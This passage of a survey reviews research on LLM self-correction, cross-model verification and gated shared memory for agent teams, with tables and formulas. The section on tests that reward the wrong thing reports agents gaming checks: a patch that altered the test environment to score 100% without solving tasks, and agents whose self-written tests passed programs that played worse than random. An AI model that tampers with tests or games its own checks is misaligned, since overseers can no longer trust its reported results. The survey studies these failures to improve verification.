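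Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially solved 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems. It then corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers but changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. Because its initial accuracy was so high, losing only 2.5% of its right answers meant it had to correct 31% of the wrong ones to break even, and it corrected 27%. Many of its reasoning traces also reached a length limit, so it might do better with a higher limit.

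Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17% to 43%, one of the largest gains in the study. But this model normally scores far above 17% on such problems, so the second pass probably made up for a poor first attempt, much as in Self-Refine's sentence task.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Zhang tested five instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. When instructions pushed models harder to change their answers, the increase in correct answers made wrong was larger than the increase in wrong answers corrected.

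An alternative is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to request a revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while selective revision raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, always revising raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but using the classifier removed the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The classifiers also needed training examples with known answers, so the method still relies on some outside evidence.

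Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks on which they expected revision to work. The clearest case is SAT, in which a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be hard, but checking a proposed answer is easy. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning problems. Each cell shows the share of all questions repaired, then the share spoiled.

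| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 17.9% / 0.0% | 14.5% / 0.4% | 3.0% / 0.0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 9.9% / 6.8% | 14.1% / 2.4% | 1.8% / 0.4% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 12.8% / 13.3% | 7.0% / 3.3% | 4.0% / 2.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% / 8.5% | 15.0% / 8.5% | 10.6% / 9.3% |

On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right ones to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro solved 97% of the formulas at first and all of them after revision. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11% of the questions correctly at first, then changed more than three quarters of those answers to wrong ones, so it was probably just guessing again. The Gemini results for this exam come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

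Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily someone could check the answers to each type of BBEH problem. Revision helped more on the types rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. They did not test whether voting among several independent answers would have helped more with the same amount of compute.

### Training models to revise

Developers can train a model to revise better, but the obvious methods tend to teach it to leave its answers unchanged. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections. Some versions of this training made the model almost stop revising. Others taught it to fix the mistakes it had made before training, but not the new ones it made afterward. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar weakness,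 because a model that gives its best answer first and then repeats it can earn as much reward as one that corrects itself.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a good second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written, so the two attempts stay different. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

$$b = k\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

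where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ is a positive constant. A repair therefore earns extra reward and a spoiled answer costs some.

| MATH, a set of competition problems | First attempt | Second attempt | Problems repaired | Problems spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

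Most of the improvement in revision came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The model is old, but the result shows that poor self-correction can be partly due to how a model was trained.

Current reasoning models often recheck their work before they answer, but the checks they make after reaching a possible answer rarely correct a mistake. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They identified where each model first reached a possible answer, then tracked its later reflections. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The reflections used 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The count leaves out mistakes that a model corrects before it reaches its first answer, and these corrections could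 matter more.

Other studies disagree about what backtracking indicates. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined long reasoning traces on competition maths and found that repeated backtracking was more common in wrong solutions than in right ones. By one measure, it occurred in 98 to 99% of wrong solutions to the 2024 problems and 77 to 80% of right ones, and it typically began later in the wrong ones. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason in internal states instead of written text. The 32% of runs that backtracked were 34% more accurate than the others. Neither comparison isolates the effect of backtracking, since a hard problem can cause both more backtracking and more wrong answers.

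### Errors in a model's own answer

A model may fail to correct an error that it can recognise. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. Tsui calls the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own answer the "blind spot". For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages and 28% of the same errors in its own text would have a blind spot of 65%.

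The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could often correct the error when prompted to try. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical example in common datasets for non-reasoning models contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while data from reasoning models contains many.

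These errors were planted and often simple. Tsui also showed models errors that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. An agent's own mistakes are presumably harder for it to recognise because it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented them.

Models can also be too lenient with their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5 write software repairs and rate whether they were correct. The researchers scored how well the ratings separated working repairs from failing ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated its repair in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated it later in the same conversation, and 0.89 in the same reply as the repair. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference,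 and a larger reasoning budget did not reliably remove the bias.

Using a fresh context is therefore an easy way to improve the review of an agent's work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this, on the hypothesis that a model treats its own work as somebody else's when it sees it in a new session. But a new context does not give the model new knowledge. If the fresh reviewer receives only the finished energy report, it also can't see the log entry that shows the missing currency.

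### Critics, other models and votes

An orchestrator can ask a second agent to check the first one's work. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, describes the benefit in terms of odds, the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If a checker accepts right answers with probability $\beta$ and wrong ones with probability $\alpha$, then for an accepted answer

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

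Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. The checker is then 6 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so an accepted answer is right 88% of the time. If a second checker of the same quality makes independent mistakes and also accepts the answer, this rises to 98%. If the second checker always agrees with the first, it stays at 88%. Aksu tested these ideas only in simulation, but the arithmetic shows why several copies of one model are a weak substitute for different kinds of check.

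Repeated checking cannot remove errors that the checker cannot detect, which are the kind that accumulated in the two-state model. In the simplest version of a model in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), each round of correction removes a fraction of the detectable errors and none of the others. For example, if 10% of answers are wrong and the checker cannot detect 40% of those errors, halving the detectable errors in each round lowers the error rate to 7%, 5.5% and then 4.75%, but never below 4%.

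Using a different model as the checker helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine tests. They compared the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted with the accuracy of all answers. The gain in accuracy was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when the checker came from the same family, and largest when it came from another family. The gain was smaller for pairs of models that gave more similar answers.

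Stronger reasoning models were worse at improving their own answers and better at checking answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already do much of their self-checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Checking helped most with maths and logic.

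A second opinion can also mislead. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading the other model's worked solution. Mistral was much the weaker of the two:

| Model solving again | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, after reading Mistral | 32 | 114 | 83.8% | 67.4% |
| Mistral, after reading Llama 3.2 | 263 | 10 | 34.6% | 85.2% |

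Both models conformed to what they had read, which helped Mistral and hurt Llama 3.2. Mistral gained a lot but ended only 1.4 points above what Llama 3.2 had scored alone. In a similar result for computer programs, a model revising 357 programs that already passed their tests broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received material from another model. Using an orchestrator to show workers each other's answers therefore requires some reason to expect that workers will adopt the better-informed agent's answer.

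A plain vote avoids this kind of influence because the answers are written independently. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. With six responses in total, the debate scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3%; with nine, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. Voting was more accurate in both cases and took less computation. But a vote fails when most copies make the same mistake, and it is of little use for an open-ended report, since no two versions will be identical.

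### When the text contains no clue

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no earlier work in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those with answers that a model can split into parts and check separately. The SAT results fit this description. So does an inconsistent proof, because a reader can find the inconsistency from the text alone by comparing each line with the ones before it, though this may be hard.

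A false fact can be consistent with everything around it. If an agent labels a dollar price as euros, rereading cannot expose the error, because 0.18 and 0.15 are both ordinary prices. A critic from another model family or a hundred agents voting on the answer would have the same difficulty.

Invented web addresses are a similar case, since an address can look right but not work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models could use a tool that tests whether an address works. In the final answers, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's addresses were dead, compared with 7.5% of the smaller GPT-5-nano's. GPT-5-nano also called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

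## When do lessons written into shared memory help, and when do they stall?

A lesson in shared memory helps if it is true and agents apply it only where it fits. A bad lesson can do more damage than a bad answer, because agents keep acting on it in later tasks. Suppose that after the accountant corrects the energy report, an agent writes the lesson "The tariff service quotes prices in dollars, so divide them by 1.20." This is true only for calls that don't name a currency. If next quarter's price worker requests euros, receives 0.15 euros and follows the lesson, it will report 0.125, and a bill of 300,000 euros will appear as 250,000.

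When agents keep every lesson they write, the harm from bad lessons can cancel the benefit of good ones and stall improvement. Most experiments find that testing each lesson on real tasks before keeping it helps, but much depends on what the test measures.

### Where harm cancels improvement

Chen and colleagues, who also derived the bound for interdependent subtasks, model what happens to a memory as agents add lessons to it. Let $V_t$ be the remaining error after $t$ updates, meaning how far the agents' results fall short of the best possible ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, each update removes a fraction $g$ of the error, while false lessons add a fixed amount $h$:

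$$V_{t+1} = (1-g)\,V_t + h$$

This has the same form as the two-state model of error propagation, with $g=p+c$ and $h=p$. The error stops changing when an update removes as much as it adds, so $gV = h$ and $V = h/g$. As in that model, the distance to the limit shrinks by a constant factor, here $1-g$, at every update:

$$V_t = \frac{h}{g} + (1-g)^t\left(V_0 - \frac{h}{g}\right)$$

With $g=0.2$, $h=0.04$ and a starting error of 0.65, the error falls to about 0.25 after ten updates and 0.205 after twenty. Further updates bring it closer to the limit of 0.20 but never below it.

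Real lessons vary in their effects, so Chen and colleagues use inequalities. If the average error after an update is at most $(1-g)V_t+h$, the long-run error is at most $h/g$. This is only an upper bound, so the error can fall below it. For example, a memory whose error halved with every update would satisfy the same inequality, and its error would approach zero.

Establishing a floor on the long-run error requires a lower bound on the error after each update. There must be a rate $g'$ and a positive amount of harm $h'$ such that, from every state the memory can reach, the average next error is at least $(1-g')V_t+h'$. The long-run error is then at least $h'/g'$. This condition is strict, because even a perfect memory ($V_t=0$) would have to get worse on average. That is plausible for an agent that must write a lesson after every task, but not for one that stops writing when it has nothing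 to add. With $g'=0.25$ and $h'=0.03$, the floor would be 0.12, and the error in the example would settle between 0.12 and 0.20. Researchers can check the condition by measuring the error before and after many updates.

### Two worlds with the same text

A language model can judge each lesson before it enters the memory, but Chen and colleagues prove that a judge that sees only generated text cannot guarantee an improvement.

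Agents at two hypothetical companies produce exactly the same text. At both, the tariff service returns 0.18 without a currency, and an agent proposes the lesson "Divide the price by 1.20." The lesson helps at company A, where the service quotes dollars, but does harm at company B, where it quotes euros. Another possible lesson, "Use the price as it is", has the opposite effects. The judge reads the same text at both companies, so it must be equally likely to accept a given lesson at either one.

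In the proof, a helpful lesson multiplies the error by $1-s$, and a harmful one moves the error the same fraction of the way towards 1, from $V$ to $s+(1-s)V$. Each accepted lesson helps one company and harms the other. The sum of the two errors therefore changes as follows:

$$V_A+V_B \;\longrightarrow\; (1-s)(V_A+V_B)+s$$

The new sum is never smaller than the old one if the old one is at most 1. This condition holds whenever both companies start with an error $e_0$ of at most one half, so at least one of them must end with an expected error of $e_0$ or more.

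For example, suppose the error at both companies starts at 0.3 and $s=0.5$. Accepting the first lesson lowers the error at A to 0.15 and raises it at B to 0.65, so the average rises to 0.40. Rejecting every lesson keeps both errors at 0.3. Accepting every lesson moves the expected error at both companies towards 0.5 if the two kinds of lesson are equally common. But a gate that could measure the actual error would accept only the lessons that help at each company. If half of the proposed lessons were helpful, the expected error would fall to about 0.02 after ten rounds.

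The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. If nine out of ten such services quoted dollars, accepting the first lesson would lower the average error from 0.3 to 0.2, so a judge with good background knowledge could still be useful. The theorem doesn't apply when the text itself settles the question, as a complete proof does. It also doesn't apply if the log contains a real observation that differs between the companies, such as an invoice, because the judge then reads different text at each.

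Many real cases lie in between, with some evidence in the text but not enough to settle the matter. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, give a bound for these. Let $a$ be the share of good changes that a gate rejects, $b$ the share of bad changes it accepts, and $D$ the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad changes give to any observation the gate could make. Then

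$$a+b \ge 1-D$$

If good and bad changes look identical, $D=0$ and the two error rates add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. If $D=0.8$, both could be as low as 10%. A judge can get closer to this bound by reading more carefully, but can't change it without new evidence.

### A gate that tests each lesson

Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm called Stochastic Reflective Memory Ascent (SRMA). It relies on a grounded check, a test whose result depends on the world and not only on generated text. Each round has five steps:

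1. A worker does the task with the current memory, and the check measures its error.
2. A model reads the result and the measurement and proposes a lesson.
3. The system adds the lesson to a copy of the memory.
4. The worker does the task again with the copy, and the check measures the error again.
5. The system keeps the copy if the measured error fell, and otherwise discards it.

For the energy report, the agents could test a lesson by recalculating an earlier quarter for which the company already has the invoice. A lesson to request the price in euros would pass because it would remove the 20% error. A lesson to round the price to two decimals would fail because it would change nothing.

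The measured error can never rise under this rule, but it can get stuck, for instance if two lessons help only in combination and the system tries them one at a time. Convergence to zero therefore takes two further assumptions. When the measured error is $R$, the chance that a round produces an acceptable lesson must be at least $c_1R^\beta$, and an accepted lesson must remove at least a fraction $c_2$ of the error on average. The expected error after the next round is then at most

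$$R - c_1c_2\,R^{1+\beta}$$

If $\beta=0$, useful lessons stay equally easy to find as the error shrinks. With $c_1=0.5$ and $c_2=0.4$, an error of 0.65 then falls to 0.07 in ten rounds, compared with 0.25 in the example without a gate. If $\beta$ is positive, useful lessons become rarer as the error shrinks, and progress slows. Chen and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.52 from three runs, so the chance of finding an acceptable lesson roughly halves when the error falls to a quarter of its value. The fitted formula predicted two other runs well, with a correlation of 0.94.

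### Noisy tests and changing conditions

The guarantee assumes that the check measures the error exactly. When an agent behaves partly at random, a useless lesson can pass because the second run happened to go better. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, a 2026 study of two methods for improving agents' instructions, estimated that on a test of 100 questions, the best of 20 proposed edits would typically appear to raise the score by 5.9 points even if none of them had any effect.

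In a more worrying case from the same study, a gate accepted one of 20 edits. The score on the test questions rose from 62.0 to 77.6, but the score on separate questions fell by 3.2 points. The 15.6-point gain is too large to be that kind of noise, so the edit may have suited those particular test questions. On maths problems, the same method gained 6 points on the test questions and 3.6 on separate ones. *SkillOpt* (2026), which introduced the method, likewise reports that scores on the two sets usually move together.

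Chen and colleagues deal with noise by requiring a clear margin. If the system tests both memories $K$ times, it accepts the new one only if its average error is lower by more than $2a$, where

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2K}}$$

and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of a mistake in that round. This is expensive. With $\delta=0.05$ and 50 tests, the error has to fall by more than 0.42. Even with 1,000 tests, it has to fall by more than 0.09, so the rule would reject many lessons that bring small but real improvements. *SAGE* (2026) and *PACE* (2026) also replace the simple comparison of scores with statistical tests.

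Testing each lesson a few times can help a lot. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a gate that tested each lesson once accepted 28.4% of the lessons that made results worse. With five tests, the share fell to 6.8%, and a version that varied the number of tests accepted 7.1% with 82 test calls instead of 225. These gates can't have used the formula with $\delta=0.05$, because with five tests it would require the error to fall by 1.3 on a scale that ends at 1.

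A lesson can also become false. If the tariff service starts quoting euros by default, the instruction to divide by 1.20 will make every price wrong, even though the lesson passed its test last year. Chen and colleagues tested this in a game where workers have hidden capacities and an orchestrator must learn where to send its budget. After ten rounds the capacities changed, so a different worker became the best choice.

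| Gate | Rounds to notice the change | Rounds to switch | Reward lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the current memory again each round | 1.2 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| Compares new lessons with an old score | 2.4 | 7.8 | 38.2 |
| Reads only text | Never, within 20 rounds | – | 85.4 |

The old memory's score is a poor standard for new lessons because the agents earned it under conditions that no longer exist. A new lesson may be the best one available now and still score lower.

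### What the main experiments found

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which lessons to keep. They used a separate measure of task error to classify lessons as harmful or helpful, so a lesson could pass the gate's own check and still count as harmful.

| Rule | Harmful lessons accepted | Helpful lessons accepted | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write no lessons | – | – | 0.65 |
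| Keep every lesson | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Text-only judge | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
| Grounded check | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

Even unfiltered lessons were better than none, and filtering them with the text-only judge helped further. The judge's two error rates add up to 62%. By the bound from Guo and colleagues, they would have added up to at least 100% if the text had contained no clue to whether a lesson was helpful, so it must have contained real evidence about many of the lessons. But the grounded check was 14 times as likely to accept a helpful lesson as a harmful one, while the text-only judge was twice as likely.

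The pattern was the same in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Each delivery earns 20 points. Each of the three kitchens makes cooperation hard in a different way.

| Kitchen | No memory | Every lesson | Text-only judge | Grounded check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped, so the cooks block each other | 180 | 240 | 280 | 320 |
| Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 140 | 180 | 220 | 280 |
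| The cooks compete for shared pots | 100 | 160 | 200 | 260 |

Each score is an average over five runs, which typically differed by one to three deliveries. All versions had the same number of model calls and game steps. But the grounded check calculated the exact minimum number of steps to the next delivery, and few real tasks have a check that informative.

The most practical test used 500 software bugs from SWE-bench. Two workers using the model Kimi K2.5 shared a memory and had up to three rounds per bug. With the gate, the system repaired 72.2% of the bugs, compared with 58.4% when it kept every lesson. A public run of a single agent with the same model repaired 70.8%.

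This comparison is weaker than it looks because the test harness that Chen and colleagues describe as the gate's grounded check also decided whether a bug counted as repaired. A gate that can run the final tests can detect a successful patch as soon as one appears. The early experiments on self-correction had a similar flaw, because they used the correct answers to determine when the model stopped revising. Some of the 13.8-point gain may therefore come from choosing the best of several attempts rather than from better lessons. Chen and colleagues also write that the two runs had the same budget, but their results table does not mark the gated run as budget-matched.

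The lead over the public run is 1.4 points, or seven bugs, and someone else carried out that run under different conditions. With a DeepSeek model and equal budgets, the gated system repaired 71.4% and a single agent 68.2%, but the harness again supplied both the gate and the score. The low result without a gate suggests that two workers who share unchecked lessons can do worse than one worker with no shared memory, although these runs were not fully comparable either.

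### Tests that reward the wrong thing

A gate keeps any lesson that raises its score, so if the score is wrong, agents will gradually fill the memory with lessons that exploit the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with incomplete tests their guarantee covers only the measured error. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating better checks, cites an audit in which 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified still had tests that accepted wrong patches. It also describes an exploit that scored 100% on this benchmark and two others without solving any tasks, because the agent's patch could alter the environment where the tests ran. A gate with that weakness would accept a lesson that taught agents to tamper with the tests.

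Aksu points out that as agents adapt to a fixed check, the checker tends to accept a larger share of the wrong answers, so its approval means less. Aksu recommends comparing the checker with results that agents have never seen and rotating in new checks. The system should treat a test that crashes or times out as a rejection.

A gate can also remove useful lessons. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies safeguards that a score barely measures. If all the test cases for the energy report are in euros, deleting the lesson "Check the currency before multiplying" doesn't lower the test score. The system may then delete it to shorten the memory, and the loss will show only when a price arrives in dollars. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) sets up a gate whose score rewards completing harmful tasks. Such a gate can make an instruction permanent because it helps agents do harm.

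The agents may even write the tests. Guo and colleagues had models spend ten rounds improving a program that plays Atari games and the tests for that program. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random. For example, GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests in all five games, although its Pong program lost by the largest possible margin.

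One remedy is a hidden test that the model cannot read or change. The system reports only whether it accepted the new version to the model, and it keeps the old version if the new one is clearly worse. On the game Breakout, this improved the average result for all six models tested. Revealing the hidden test's scores made the results worse for five of the six, probably because the models began to adapt to the scores.

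The hidden test's benefit looks smaller when the number of proposals is equal. The final programs averaged 7.7 across four models without protection, 13.9 when the system could keep the old version based on the models' own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden test. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to keep an older version. The hidden test also led to wrong choices. In one run, the system used it to choose a program whose real score was 13.8 over its predecessor, which had scored 17.6.

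### Gated memory on separate tasks

A fairer test of gated memory uses one set of tasks to select lessons and another to score the agents. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that work on electronic health records. After each batch of tasks, a model proposes up to four changes to a small library of lessons. The system tries each change on up to 36 earlier tasks, about half of which the agents had failed. It accepts a change only if the change repairs more tasks than it breaks and breaks no more than the current library does. The table shows results on separate test tasks from two versions of the benchmark.

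| Model | Version 1, no lessons | Version 1, gated lessons | Version 2, no lessons | Version 2, gated lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.6% | 88.8% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% | 70.0% | 20.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5% | 84.9% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 45.1% | 85.4% | 59.9% | 63.3% |

The gains on version 1 are among the clearest evidence that a gate can help. Without validation, writing lessons was no better than having none. The gains on version 2 were smaller, and the two GPT models gained little or nothing. On unfamiliar types of task in version 2, three of the five models did worse with the lessons than without them. Moll and colleagues also added their gate, which can only test for what its tasks contain, to five other memory methods. It improved all five on familiar types of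 task and none on unfamiliar ones.

Testing required about 3.7 times as many model calls during learning as the simplest methods did. But the finished library averaged only five lessons and 5,600 tokens, while the larger memories of competing methods reached 34,000 to 53,000 tokens. Agents have to read these tokens every time they use the memory.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for cases where a lesson should not apply. Each lesson must state when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what result to expect. The system then tests the lesson on tasks it should improve, similar-looking tasks where it could do harm, and tasks the agent already solves. The rule about dividing by 1.20 would fail on a call that requested euros. The system could then narrow the rule to calls that name no currency and test it again.

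In one run, this gate accepted 104 of 380 lessons. Another 101 improved the tasks they were meant for, but the gate rejected them because they failed 23% of the counterexamples on average. When Tang and colleagues removed the counterexamples, the share of harmful lessons among those accepted rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Task success changed less. On WebArena, the agents solved 39.8% of the tasks with the full gate, 37.4% without counterexamples and 36.7% when a language model judged the lessons. *Live-Evo* (2026) uses a weaker check, which repeats the task that produced the lesson and keeps the lesson if the score clearly improves. This can show that a lesson helps with that task, but not whether it does harm elsewhere.

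### When memory keeps growing

Unchecked lessons can reverse an agent's progress as well as stall it. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent collect lessons from 50 command-line tasks over five rounds. Without a gate to check the lessons, its success rate rose to 62% with 105 lessons and then fell to 50% with 179. With a gate, it rose in every round and reached 72% with 37 lessons. The simple equation for $V$ cannot produce such a peak, because with constant $g$ and $h$ the error moves steadily towards its limit. So as the memory filled up, either the harm per update must have grown or the benefit must have shrunk.

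A mistake can survive in later lessons after somebody deletes the original, because the model reads old lessons while it writes new ones. Removing the eight lessons that Shang and colleagues identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Removing those eight and all the lessons derived from them recovered 6.7. This is the strongest argument for testing lessons before they enter the memory rather than afterwards.

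Shang and colleagues' gate combines several checks, and a trial on separate tasks helped the most. The success rate fell by 10 points without this trial and by 4 without a review by a language model. Choosing lessons that work well together added 8 points, which suggests that lessons that are harmless on their own can still conflict.

The figures above all come from the tasks that the lessons were based on. On 25 new tasks, the gated lessons raised the same model's success rate from 32% to 44%, a difference of only three tasks. On a separate set of 200 short command-line tasks, the agent solved 57.5% with three basic lessons, 65.5% with the ungated memory and 69.0% with the gated one, so the ungated memory, though bloated, still helped with simple work. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) found a larger gap in software repair, where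 the agent resolved 92.3% of tasks with 26 validated items and 80.0% with 453 unvalidated ones.

Other systems hardly needed their gates. In *FlowEvo* (2026), accepting lessons from failed runs as well as successful ones lowered the success rate only from 85.6% to 84.1%. *FlowEvo* also stops using a lesson if agents do worse with it, which added 5 points, so this later check may have caught bad lessons after they were accepted. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a run in which the system ignored its gate's results. The gate had measured two of three updates as harmful, by 10.4 and 6.2 points, but the apparent harm was noise, since all three updated versions of the memory scored 14.5 to 18.0 points higher than the original on separate tasks. A strict gate can therefore reject good lessons, and a system with other safeguards may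 lose little without one.

### Keeping the records instead of the lessons

A model that keeps rewriting its lessons can make them worse, even when they come from correct solutions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to visual puzzles and had it update a set of lessons after each one. They report that its accuracy on 19 of these puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. The starting figure is inflated because they had chosen puzzles that the model had already solved. In a fairer repetition with 33 puzzles and ten runs, accuracy averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten passes. Accuracy did not decline when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once.

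Newer models also declined when they could inspect, revise and delete their own notes:

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its starting level. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to lessons that combine unrelated tasks or lose the conditions under which they apply. In the energy report, for example, "Divide by 1.20 if the call named no currency" might become "Divide by 1.20" after a few rewrites.

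A system can instead store execution records and write lessons only when an agent needs them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this with three open models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. For each new task, their system retrieves records of similar tasks and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model derive advice from them, which it discards after the task. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved 40.6% of the tasks without memory, 49.0% with stored lessons, 53.5% with stored records and 59.9% with temporary advice.

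The effects of temporary advice can accumulate even though the advice itself cannot. If bad advice leads an agent to convert a price that was already in euros, the record of that run stays in the store, and a model may later derive the same advice from it. Wang and colleagues therefore store the outcome of each run with its record, so the model can tell successes from failures. But if an error goes undetected, the stored outcome would also be wrong.
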